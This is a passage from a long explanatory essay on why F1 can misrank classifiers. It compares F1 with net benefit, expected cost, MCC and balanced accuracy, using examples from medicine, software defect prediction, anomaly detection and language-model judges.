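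Ranking by F1 therefore differs from ranking by the user's costs and benefits only when the number of extra false alarms per extra hit falls between the limit set by F1 and the user's own r. This can happen with the two tools for finding flawed coding tasks, SPICE and the plain prompt. SPICE caught eight more flawed tasks but threw out 21 more sound ones, or about 2.6 sound tasks for each extra flawed one. That is below the limit of 3 at the prompt's F1 of 0.50, so SPICE has the higher F1. But a developer who would give up only two sound tasks to remove a flawed one is better off with the prompt.

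The limit also falls as systems improve. A team that raises its F1 from 0.5 to 0.8 and keeps choosing by F1 will accept half as many false alarms per extra hit as before, although a missed tumour is just as harmful. The limit never falls below 1, so between two systems with the same trade-off, choosing by F1 always means accepting at least one false alarm per extra hit, even if the user considers false alarms the worse error.

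### The threshold that maximises F1

For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the relative harm of misses and false alarms determines the best threshold. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the medical version of this rule, in which a doctor treats a patient when the probability of disease times the gain from treating a sick person exceeds the probability of no disease times the harm of treating a healthy one. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1 + r), which is 10% when r is 9 and 20% when r is 4. The rule requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 10% of the patients given a 10% risk have the disease.

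The threshold that maximises F1 is usually different from the one that the costs and benefits require. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that with calibrated probabilities the best threshold for F1 is half the classifier's highest achievable F1. This follows from the exchange rate, because lowering the threshold raises F1 as long as the next item's probability of being positive is above half the current F1. A hospital with an r of 9 needs a threshold of 0.10, which maximises F1 only if the classifier's highest achievable F1 is 0.20. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold that maximises it never exceeds 0.5, which is too low for anyone with an r below 1.

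The threshold also depends on which other items are in the batch. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an item with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in its batch, flagging the item maximises expected F1. If the batch contains many other items with probabilities of 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3 and the threshold is about 1/3, so the item is not flagged. In a clinic, a patient's referral would then depend on who else was on the list, whereas under the cost rule it depends only on the patient's own risk and on r.

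Adjusting the threshold can change F1 a great deal. *Theory of Optimizing Pseudolinear Performance Measures* (2015) tested several methods on 100,000 examples from an illustrative data set with few positives. Without threshold tuning, the highest F1 was 58.0%. Tuning brought two of the methods to 67.5%, the maximum possible on those data. Two published systems could therefore differ by nine points just because one team tuned its threshold and the other did not.

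Lipton and colleagues proved that when a classifier has learned nothing and gives every item the same probability, flagging every item maximises its expected F1, however rare the positives are. Suppose that ten items in 1,000 are positive and r is 9. Flagging nothing misses ten positives, which is as bad as 90 false alarms. Flagging everything produces 990 false alarms, yet it has the higher F1.

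Lipton and colleagues ran into this problem while tagging biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms. They set a threshold for each term to maximise the average of the terms' F1 scores. In the output, they found several very rare terms, including "Platypus", on more than a third of the test documents. The classifier had almost no information about platypuses, so its best F1 for that term was about 0.0005 and the threshold about 0.0002. At that score, it can add roughly 4,300 wrong tags per correct one without lowering F1. For "Humans", with an F1 of 0.92, it can add only 1.2. No librarian would want both ratios, but the problem was hard to see in an average over thousands of terms.

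### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical statisticians have a measure that keeps the exchange rate fixed. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) wanted to compare prediction models by their clinical consequences, using only the data researchers test them on. Their example was whether a surgeon treating prostate cancer should remove all of the seminal vesicles, two small glands behind the bladder, or leave their tips in place. Removing them lowers the risk that the cancer returns if it has spread there, while leaving the tips helps to preserve continence. The surgeon has to choose before a pathologist can confirm whether it has spread.

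Vickers and Elkin began with the threshold probability, the risk at which a patient would just opt for treatment. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more, but not if it were lower. He implicitly considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. With t as the threshold probability,

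net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of people or items assessed. At a threshold probability of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one hit. System A's net benefit is 0.090 − 0.060/9, or 0.083. That makes it as good as a system that finds 83 positives per 1,000 items and raises no false alarms. B's is 0.060 − 0.005/9, or 0.059.

| Threshold probability | False alarms worth one hit | System A | System B | Flag everything |
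|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.089 | 0.060 | 0.091 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.083 | 0.059 | 0.000 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.075 | 0.059 | −0.125 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.030 | 0.055 | −0.800 |
| 80% | 0.25 | −0.150 | 0.040 | −3.500 |

Flagging nothing always has a net benefit of zero, so at a threshold probability of 80%, system A is worse than having no classifier. At 1%, flagging everything is better than using either system, even though its F1 is only 0.18. Net benefit ranks systems as expected cost does when r is (1 − t)/t, because it equals prevalence minus the ratio of expected cost to the cost of a miss. A has a higher net benefit than B at every threshold probability below about 35%, which corresponds to an r of 1.83.

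A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability. For a model that outputs probabilities, the analyst relabels the patients at each threshold, so the numbers of hits and false alarms change along the curve. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, work through a hypothetical model for deciding which men with a raised blood marker need a prostate biopsy. They stop the curve at 20% because they think it unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. The model has the highest net benefit except at thresholds below 2% or 3%, where biopsying everyone is better. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing a serious cancer.

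The threshold probability can depend on facts about treatment as well as personal preference. In another example from Vickers and colleagues, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives one patient in a hundred a side effect that is just as bad. For a patient with a 10% risk, the drug lowers that risk by one percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect, so 10% is the break-even risk. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the break-even risk would be 5% and missing a patient at risk would do about twice as much harm, but the F1 of a model that predicts heart attacks would not change.

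### F1 on an ovarian cancer model

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) assessed 32 measures by two criteria. The first is that a measure should be proper, meaning that a model with incorrect probabilities cannot be expected to outscore one with the correct probabilities. The second is that it should either be purely statistical or correctly account for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, 14 met one, and only F1 met neither. They call F1 "inadvisable" for models that support clinical decisions. The version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), also reports that only F1 fails both criteria.

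Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the measures with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. The estimate can help to decide between advanced and conservative surgery, and clinical guidance often recommends a threshold of 10%. Among 894 women, 434 had malignant tumours, 23% more than the model predicted. They therefore recalibrated the probabilities, which kept the patients in the same order but moved more of them above 10%. The counts below for the recalibrated model follow from its published error rates.

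| At a 10% threshold | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant tumours flagged | 414 | 427 |
| Malignant tumours missed | 20 | 7 |
| Benign tumours flagged | 164 | 269 |
| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

The recalibrated model found 13 more cancers but also flagged 105 more benign tumours, about eight for each extra cancer. A 10% threshold implies that up to nine are acceptable, so net benefit barely changed. But F1 dropped sharply, because at an F1 of 0.818 the score rises only if there are fewer than 1.44 false alarms per extra cancer found. Anyone choosing by F1 would have kept the miscalibrated model and missed nearly three times as many cancers.

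Tuning the threshold to F1 would not have solved the problem. Recalibration preserves the order of the patients, so the recalibrated model can also reach an F1 of at least 0.818. By the result of Lipton and colleagues, its best threshold for F1 is then about 41% or higher. Clinicians from several countries had told the researchers that reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%. The F1 threshold would be just above that range and four times the recommended value.

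The two objections to F1 are not equally strong. Accuracy, Youden's index and the other classification measures in the review are also improper at a 10% threshold, so the first objection is not specific to F1. The second objection is that F1 omits true negatives, but the formula for expected cost omits them too. On a fixed test set, F1 differs from expected cost because the rate at which it trades false positives against false negatives changes with the score. Van Calster and colleagues also exempt tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where true negatives are not well defined.

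### Unknown and disputed costs

The clinicians' range of 5% to 40% corresponds to an r between 19 and 1.5. When experts disagree this much, it is understandable that researchers use a score that doesn't require them to choose a ratio. A team that releases a classifier for others to use may have no idea how much harm its errors will do to those users.

Vickers and colleagues reply that nobody can use a model for a decision without a threshold. If no one can say whether a 40% risk is high or low, the prediction gives no guidance. That answer works well for a hospital but less well for the team that releases the classifier. Still, not knowing r is no reason to use F1, which replaces r with (2 − F)/F, a number that nobody chose. Reporting results over a plausible range of r would be more informative, and sometimes one system is better across the whole range. A beats B for every r from 1.83 upwards,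 which covers most of the clinicians' range.

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should start from the consequences of decisions. Evaluators should ask whether each decision stands alone or a quota limits how many items people can act on, and whether they know the threshold when they choose the model. The paper's table of recommendations does not include F1. For separate decisions with a known threshold, it recommends net benefit. For a quota, it recommends scores such as the precision of the top K items, which suits the fraud team that can check only 65 payments. When the threshold is uncertain, it recommends scores that average the cost over many thresholds, such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcomes.

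They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to identify which metrics appeared in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and confirmed a few of its results by hand. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and in 61.3% at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC-ROC, the probability that a model scores a random positive item above a random negative one. F1 appeared in fewer than a quarter of the papers at each conference. Replacing F1 with accuracy would not make evaluations more sensitive to costs, because accuracy fixes r at 1.

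Flores and colleagues illustrate the use of a range of thresholds with breast cancer prevention, where experts have proposed giving the drug tamoxifen at risks of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. They trained one model to concentrate on risks around 2%. Over all thresholds, its Brier score was much worse than that of three other models, 0.0415 against 0.0263 (lower is better). Over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, it had the lowest average loss, 0.000545 against 0.000662. The choice of model was clear despite the experts' disagreement, because their proposed thresholds covered only a small part of the scale.

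Averaging over a range of thresholds brings back the problem of choosing weights. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) compares decision curves with cost curves, a method from computer science that plots expected cost instead of net benefit. The two methods select the same model at any single threshold, but they can disagree across a range. This is because net benefit fixes the value of a hit at 1 and lets the penalty for a false alarm grow as the threshold rises, while the cost curves examined in the paper fix the sum of the costs of a miss and a false alarm.

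For example, system A is better than system B by either method at a threshold of 10%, and B is better at 50%. Averaged over the two thresholds, B's net benefit is higher (0.0572 against 0.0567), but A's cost is lower (0.050 against 0.059). Which average is right depends on what people disagree about. Flores and colleagues point out that patients considering prostate screening may agree about the value of survival but differ over how bad the side effects of treatment are. A decision curve holds the value of treating a true positive constant, but for these patients that value depends on how much they mind the side effects.

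Prevalence, as well as costs, can change between the laboratory and the clinic. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that a clinical score should allow for a different prevalence in use, reflect the relative cost of errors and reward calibrated probabilities. They criticise accuracy and AUC-ROC, and propose a score that averages performance over a plausible range of prevalences. F1 would not meet their requirements either. It changes with prevalence, but not in a way that reflects the costs of errors, and it ignores the probabilities once they have been converted into predicted labels.

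### Can beta stand in for a cost ratio?

F-beta lets a user state a preference, and Hand and colleagues list it, unlike F1, among the measures that take account of costs. But its exchange rate between false alarms and hits also changes with the score, as F1's does. If F is now the F-beta score, flagging another batch raises it when more than F/(1 + beta²) of the new items are positive. *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) derives a matching upper limit of 1/(1 + beta²) for the best threshold. With beta at 2, the threshold cannot exceed 0.2, so anyone ranking by F2 accepts at least four false alarms per extra hit. When F2 is 0.5, they accept up to nine.

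Matching a given r requires

beta² = F × (1 + r) − 1

When r is 9, the right beta is close to 3 for a score near 1, about 2.6 for a score of 0.8, 2 for a score of 0.5, and 1 for a score of 0.2. A user therefore has to know roughly how well the systems will score before choosing a beta.

For good classifiers, the square root of r is a reasonable approximation for β. On the ADNEX data, F3 rises from 0.923 to 0.928 after recalibration, in line with net benefit. F2, a common choice when recall matters more than precision, falls from 0.895 to 0.878 and so still scores the model that misses more cancers higher.

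The approximation fails when positives are rare and scores are low. The classifier from the prevalence table that finds 900 of 1,000 sick people in a population of 100,000 and raises 4,950 false alarms has an F3 of 0.606. Suppose a lower threshold finds 50 more sick people but raises 600 more false alarms, or 12 for each additional sick person found. F3 rises to 0.613, but for a user with an r of 9, the cost of the errors also rises, from 5,850 to 6,000.

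For some users, no value of beta works. Suppose a user considers losing one legitimate message as bad as receiving four junk ones, so r is 0.25. This user wants a filter to delete another batch only if more than 80% of it is junk. Setting beta to zero turns F-beta into precision, its strictest version, but a filter with a precision of 0.7 can still raise its score by deleting a batch that is 75% junk. Expected cost works for this user, and calculating it requires only r and the two error counts.

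## Recalculated comparisons: how often the choice of metric changes the winner

Two metrics can rank the same pair of systems in opposite orders, as they do with systems A and B. Researchers can measure how often this happens in published research by rescoring the same predictions with a different metric.

### Software defect prediction

Software teams have limited time for testing, so they would like to know which parts of a program are likely to contain bugs. Hundreds of studies have compared classifiers that predict this, often by F1. Yao and Shepperd (2021), in *The impact of using biased performance metrics on software defect prediction research*, checked how many of these comparisons come out differently under another metric, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). This is the ordinary correlation between predicted and true labels when positive counts as 1 and negative as 0:

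MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

MCC is 1 when every label is right, −1 when every label is wrong, and about 0 for guessing. Unlike F1, it includes true negatives, which matter here because a team can spend less time testing components that the classifier correctly clears.

An example in Yao and Shepperd (2020), *Assessing Software Defection Prediction Performance*, has 20 components, 10 of them defective. One classifier flags five defective components and five sound ones, which is no better than tossing a coin, and gets an F1 of 0.50 and an MCC of 0. Another flags six defective components and seven sound ones. Its F1 is higher, at 0.52, but its MCC is lower, at −0.10, because it flags sound components more often than defective ones.

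Yao and Shepperd found 38 refereed studies, published between 2012 and 2020, that reported both F1 and MCC. For each data set in a study, they took the classifiers two at a time and checked whether the two metrics ranked them in the same order, so five classifiers tested on one data set gave ten comparisons. Of the 12,471 comparisons, 2,737 (21.95%) reversed when MCC replaced F1. In their 2020 review, which covered eight studies and 4,017 comparisons, 23% reversed.

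Reversals were more common when the two F1 scores were close:

| Gap between the F1 scores | Comparisons | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third (below 0.031) | 4,080 | 1,364 | 33% |
| Middle third | 4,438 | 943 | 21% |
| Largest third | 3,953 | 430 | 11% |

A result in the smallest third has about a one in three probability of pointing the wrong way. Yao and Shepperd write that it is as likely as not to do so, but they misread their figure of 0.502, which is the odds of a reversal (1,364 reversals to 2,716 non-reversals). Close scores are typical in this field, where the median gap was 0.06, but only 426 of the 2,737 reversals were near-ties, with an F1 gap below 0.01.

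Yao and Shepperd's 95% confidence interval for the overall share, 21.9% to 22.0%, is too narrow. With this many comparisons, it should run from about 21.2% to 22.7% even if they were all independent, and they are not, because each classifier's score enters several comparisons. One study supplied 1,890 results and another only six, and a few large studies with many reversals pulled the overall share above that of the typical study.

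In the 2020 review, Yao and Shepperd found only a weak relationship between prevalence and reversals, with somewhat more reversals on data sets closer to half defective. Since F1 depends on prevalence, one might expect more reversals where defects are very rare or very common. Extreme prevalence did produce the oddest individual scores. On one data set from Log4j, a logging library, more than 95% of the components were defective, and some classifiers had an F1 close to 1 but an MCC around or below zero. Flagging every component there would have given an F1 of at least 0.97.

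Many studies could be affected. Yao and Shepperd estimated that about 800 defect-prediction studies had used F1 in the previous five years, based on a search and a sample of the papers it returned. *On the Use of Evaluation Measures for Defect Prediction Studies* reviewed 111 studies from 2010 to 2020 and found that more than half relied either on a single measure or on a set of measures prone to bias when the classes are unbalanced.

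Yao and Shepperd call the reversed results erroneous. That is fair only if MCC ranks the classifiers correctly, and they acknowledge that they treat misses and false alarms as equally serious. If the two are equally serious, the better classifier is the one that makes fewer errors, and MCC does not always rank that one first. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 components are defective. One classifier finds five of them with no false alarms, making 95 errors, and another finds 90 with 100 false alarms, making 110. The first has an MCC of 0.21 and the second 0.60. Most managers would probably prefer the second, but only because they think that shipping a bug is worse than testing a sound component.

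### Random alarms that beat real detectors

Anomaly detectors check a stream of readings, from a spacecraft or factory for instance, for signs of a fault. A fault usually affects many readings in a row, and one alarm may be enough to alert an engineer. Many researchers therefore apply a rule called point adjustment before they calculate F1. If a detector flags at least one reading in an anomalous episode, they count every reading in that episode as detected.

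Suppose a stream of 10,000 readings contains one episode of 500. A useless detector flags each reading with a probability of 1%, so on average it flags five readings inside the episode and 95 outside. It has a 99% chance of flagging at least one reading in the episode. A working detector flags 400 readings inside and 150 outside.

| | Random flags | Working detector |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous readings flagged | 5 | 400 |
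| Normal readings flagged | 95 | 150 |
| F1 | 0.017 | 0.762 |
| F1 after point adjustment | 0.913 | 0.870 |

The adjustment raises the random detector's true positives from five to 500 and leaves its false positives at 95. This is possible because the episodes are long. If the same 500 anomalous readings came in 50 episodes of ten, the random detector would hit only about one episode in ten, and its adjusted F1 would be about 0.15.

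*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (Kim et al., 2021) showed, both mathematically and by experiment, that giving each reading a random anomaly score can produce a high adjusted F1 on the field's own benchmarks. According to *Self-Supervised Time-Series Anomaly Detection Using Learnable Data Augmentation* (2024), the random scores got the highest adjusted F1 on most of the benchmark data sets, ahead of the best published methods, and the lowest ordinary F1. This is stronger evidence against a metric than ranking classifiers differently from MCC, because random alarms are useless, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which of two real classifiers is more useful.

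Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, PA%K, which applies the adjustment only if the detector flags at least K% of an episode. With K at 20, the random detector in the example falls back to 0.017 and the working one stays at 0.870. But the rule no longer matches the original reason for the adjustment, because an engineer who needs only one alarm gains nothing from the other 99. For such cases, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023) recommends a composite F-score, which combines the share of episodes detected with the precision of the individual flags. On this metric, the random detector scores 0.10 and the working one 0.84. The paper also describes versions that give credit only for alarms in the first few readings of an episode, which would suit an engineer who has to act quickly.

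Some researchers still reported point-adjusted F1 in 2026, although several alternatives were available. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports it alongside ordinary F1 and a summary of PA%K over all values of K, but notes that the adjusted score can overestimate performance. *PaAno* (2026) blames point adjustment and threshold tuning for "an illusion of effectiveness" around sophisticated methods. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* concludes that it remains unclear which detectors perform best, largely because of flawed evaluation.

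The replacement metrics also needed testing, and most of the evidence for them came from the people who had proposed them. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, ran detectors with no skill, such as random numbers and regularly spaced spikes, on 250 series with one anomaly each. For every metric, Lyu counted the series on which a no-skill detector scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. Some researchers run a method several times and publish the best run, so Lyu also scored the no-skill detectors on their best of several attempts.

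| Metric | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1 | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUC-ROC | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

All the replacement metrics were fairly good at distinguishing real detectors from a single random attempt. Affiliation F1, which gives credit for flags close in time to an episode, did worst. A single random attempt typically scored 0.68 on it, so a few more attempts were often enough to match the real detectors.

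A random detector's AUC-ROC is 0.5 on average, but it varies widely when a series contains only one episode, so the best score from many attempts can be high by luck. The area under the precision-recall curve is much less affected by luck, because a random detector's precision stays near the prevalence, which was about 0.3% in these series. Results were similar on most of the other benchmarks Lyu tried, although on one, random detectors also reached a high score on a precision-recall metric after many attempts. Lyu recommends reporting single runs, or at least stating the number of runs.

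### Several calculations called F1

Two papers that both report F1 may have calculated it differently. This can happen in cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into parts called folds and test on each fold in turn after training on the rest. In *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010), George Forman and Martin Scholz described three ways to combine the results. Researchers can average the F1 scores of the folds, calculate F1 from the mean precision and mean recall across folds, or add up the counts from all the folds and calculate F1 once.

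Suppose two folds contain ten positive items each. An erratic classifier finds all ten in the first fold with no false alarms, but only two in the second, with two false alarms. A steady classifier finds seven positives and raises three false alarms in each fold.

| Calculation | Erratic classifier | Steady classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the folds' F1 scores | 0.643 | 0.700 |
| F1 of average precision and average recall | 0.667 | 0.700 |
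| F1 of the summed counts | 0.706 | 0.700 |

The erratic classifier wins only if F1 is calculated from the summed counts. Forman and Scholz found by experiment that this was the only method without a notable bias, and that the others were especially unreliable when positives were rare. That is a good reason to use it for estimating F1, but someone who relies on a classifier every day might still care that the erratic one nearly failed on half of the data.

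Macro F1, a common score for tasks with several classes, has a similar problem because researchers calculate it in two ways. Most treat each class in turn as the positive one and average the resulting F1 scores. Others average the precisions and the recalls over the classes, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Juri Opitz and Sebastian Burst showed in *Macro F1 and Macro F1* (2019) that the two results can differ by as much as 0.5 and can rank classifiers differently.

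System B beats system A under both formulas. The first gives A 0.840 and B 0.851, and the second gives A 0.851 and B 0.863. But if one paper reported A's score using the second formula and another reported B's using the first, the two systems would appear tied at 0.851.

When the labels come from a rating scale, F1 also depends on where researchers split the scale into two classes. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowd workers and language models rate supportive replies in 200 conversations. One question asked, on a seven-point scale, how far a reply would make the other person feel accepted. When the crowd's ratings were compared with an expert's, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 out of 100 across the six possible splits, such as between 3 and 4. It was 16.4 when the seven ratings were treated as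 separate classes.

The ratings were the same throughout. A low cut makes nearly every reply positive, which makes a high F1 easy to get. If 90% of the replies are above the cut, a rater who calls every reply positive gets an F1 of 94.7. F1 also depends on the number of points on the scale. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 on three-point questions and 32.0 on seven-point ones, partly because exact agreement is less likely when there are more options. Kumar and colleagues preferred to measure agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that corrects for chance and penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. They used the agreement among experts as the benchmark for everyone else.

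### Choosing a language model as a judge

AI developers often use one language model, called a judge, to label other models' responses, for example by whether they break a safety rule. They then compare models by the share of responses the judge flags. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that F1 is the wrong metric for choosing a judge, and they recommend balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as Sebastiani's K, because it equals (K + 1)/2 when both classes are present.

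Their argument starts from what the judge is for. If a model breaks the rule in a share x of its responses, and the judge has recall r and false-positive rate f, the judge will on average flag a share

rx + f(1 − x)

of them. When two models differ by some amount in their true rates, the flagged shares therefore differ by (r − f) times that amount, and r − f is K. A judge with a higher K shrinks real differences less.

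Collot and colleagues give an example in which the choice of metric changes which of two judges ranks higher. The judges labelled 1,000 responses, 83 of them violations. The more sensitive judge caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses, while the more cautious one caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The cautious judge has the higher F1 (0.47 to 0.45) and the higher accuracy, but the sensitive judge has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

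They conclude that the sensitive judge is better, but their formula leaves out sampling noise. Suppose developers check 1,000 responses from each of two models, which break the rule 5% and 10% of the time. The sensitive judge would show an average gap of 3.1 percentage points and the cautious one 2.5. However, the sensitive judge's extra false alarms make its estimates noisier. For both judges the gap is about 1.7 times its standard error, so they are about equally likely to put the two models in the right order. The cautious judge does slightly better if the true rates are 1% and 2%, and the sensitive judge does if they are 20% and 25%.

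Collot and colleagues do account for noise in a simulation of 100,000 cases, each with three judges with random error rates and five models that broke the rule at rates between 1% and 50%. Balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked the models best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. This result is more informative than a count of reversals because we can check whether a judge ranks models correctly without using any of the four metrics. The judges were unrealistic, though, because recall and the false-positive rate were equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. About half of the judges therefore flagged acceptable responses at a higher rate than violations. Developers usually choose between judges that are all better than guessing, and the simulation doesn't show how much the metric matters in that situation.

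### Reasoning and false alarms

A single change to a classifier can also raise one score and lower another. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared how language models classified texts when they wrote out their reasoning first and when they answered directly. The tasks included detecting unsafe prompts and responses, and detecting hallucinations, here meaning answers unsupported by the documents supplied with the question.

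They measured accuracy at the models' default threshold. They also measured recall after raising the threshold until each model wrongly flagged at most 1% of negative items. A service that handles mostly harmless requests may need a false-positive rate that low. The table gives averages over several data sets for two models trained for these tasks.

| | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
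| Llama-3-8B, safety: accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety: recall at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, safety: recall at 5% false positives | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucinations: accuracy | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucinations: recall at 1% false positives | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Lynx-8B, hallucinations: recall at 5% false positives | 60.5% | 59.0% |

At its default threshold, the reasoning version of the safety classifier wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts. In a service with a million safe requests a day, that would be 153,000 false alarms. An operator who could accept only 10,000 a day would catch nearly three times as many unsafe texts by turning the reasoning off.

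Chegini and colleagues trace the loss to overconfidence. As a model reasons, its estimated probability tends to move towards 0 or 1, even when its final answer is wrong. In one case, the probability that a safe text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. When many mistakes have probabilities as high as those of correct detections, raising the threshold cannot remove the mistakes without removing correct detections too.

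The pattern had exceptions. On questions about Covid-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. On the safety task, reasoning lowered the accuracy of a version of DeepSeek-R1 from 81.9% to 80.2%. Averaging the scores produced with and without reasoning often kept most of the benefits of both. Chegini and colleagues point out that earlier studies of safety classifiers with reasoning reported strong F1 scores but did not check performance at low false-positive rates.

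### Which metric is right?

The share of comparisons that reverse depends on the replacement metric as well as on F1. Systems A and B would count as a reversal in some studies and not in others:

| Measure | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.720 | 0.727 | B |
| MCC | 0.700 | 0.723 | B |
| Accuracy | 0.930 | 0.955 | B |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.917 | 0.797 | A |

Yao and Shepperd's method would count this pair among the 78% of comparisons that MCC leaves unchanged. Yet B scores higher on both F1 and MCC, even though it is the worse system for the hospital that considers a miss as bad as nine false alarms. If Yao and Shepperd had used balanced accuracy instead, the pair would have counted as a reversal, and that reversal would be a mistake for someone who considers the two errors equally bad. A reversal rate of 22% therefore does not mean that the less useful system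 had the higher F1 in 22% of comparisons. The true figure could be higher or lower, and the 38 studies do not report how bad each type of error is, which we would need to know to calculate it.

Random detectors avoid this problem because everyone can agree in advance that they are useless. They can show that a metric is unfit for a purpose by scoring well on it, as they did on point-adjusted F1. A low score for random detectors is much weaker evidence that a metric is fit, because the metric can rank every working detector above them and still put the working detectors in the wrong order for their users.

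## How a metric is tested against the property it stands for

With two working classifiers, nobody knows in advance which will help people more, so someone has to find out without using the metric.

Researchers test a metric by naming the property it is supposed to stand for, measuring that property independently, and checking whether the metric predicts it. A bank that wants to save money could run several fraud classifiers for a month each and compare the savings with the F1 scores. The check should use systems and settings that played no part in choosing the metric, because a metric can fit the original ones by luck. For example, five systems can be ranked in 120 orders. If researchers try 50 metrics that each rank the five at random, there is a 34% chance that at least one matches the true order exactly.

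### Kinds of validity

Much of the vocabulary for this kind of testing comes from psychology, where researchers try to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply it to computer systems. They treat validity as a matter of degree, and researchers support it with several kinds of evidence.

One of their examples is a type of model that US healthcare systems use to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help with complex health problems. The models are based on the assumption that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and many use the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need.

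Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers all of a property and nothing else. The cost of care has poor content validity as a measure of health because it also reflects access to care. A very ill patient who rarely gets to see a doctor may have low costs. F1 is an incomplete measure of usefulness because it leaves out waiting time, presentation and the harm each error does.

Convergent validity is the extent to which a measure agrees with other measures of the same property. Those other measures need to be sound. Jacobs and Wallach discuss COMPAS, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, which counts arrests as if they were crimes. It would probably agree with other scores that rely on arrests, which would be falsely reassuring. F1 and MCC agreed on 78% of the comparisons in defect prediction, but both are computed from the same confusion matrix, so their agreement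 may be falsely reassuring too.

Predictive validity is how well a measure predicts something that is related to the property but was not used to compute the measure. For the healthcare models, an obvious thing to check is how well they predict patients' actual health. A study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which Jacobs and Wallach describe, found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy. Only 18% of the patients one model selected for extra help were Black.

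Jacobs and Wallach distinguish predictive validity from accurate prediction on new data. A high F1 on unseen payments shows that a classifier can predict the labels of new payments, but researchers need financial data to learn whether F1 predicts how much money the bank will save.

A measure can also be consistent without being valid. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, links random errors to poor reliability and systematic errors to poor validity. Jacobs and Wallach describe an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of teacher effectiveness one year and 96 the next, which suggests the measure was unreliable. F1 doesn't have this problem on a fixed set of labels and predictions, because the calculation always gives the same result, but this consistency doesn't show whether the result matters to anyone.

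### How often benchmark makers check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how well the makers of language-model benchmarks support their claims about what the benchmarks measure. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, and further screening left 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. A team of 29 experts then answered a set of questions about each paper.

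Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were for contested concepts such as harmlessness. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of validity, though some of that evidence was only the authors' argument that their design captured what users wanted. Fewer than a third (31.2%) compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most of the papers could not tell whether a small lead was due to chance.

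The percentages are approximate because the questions required judgement. Two experts reviewed each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

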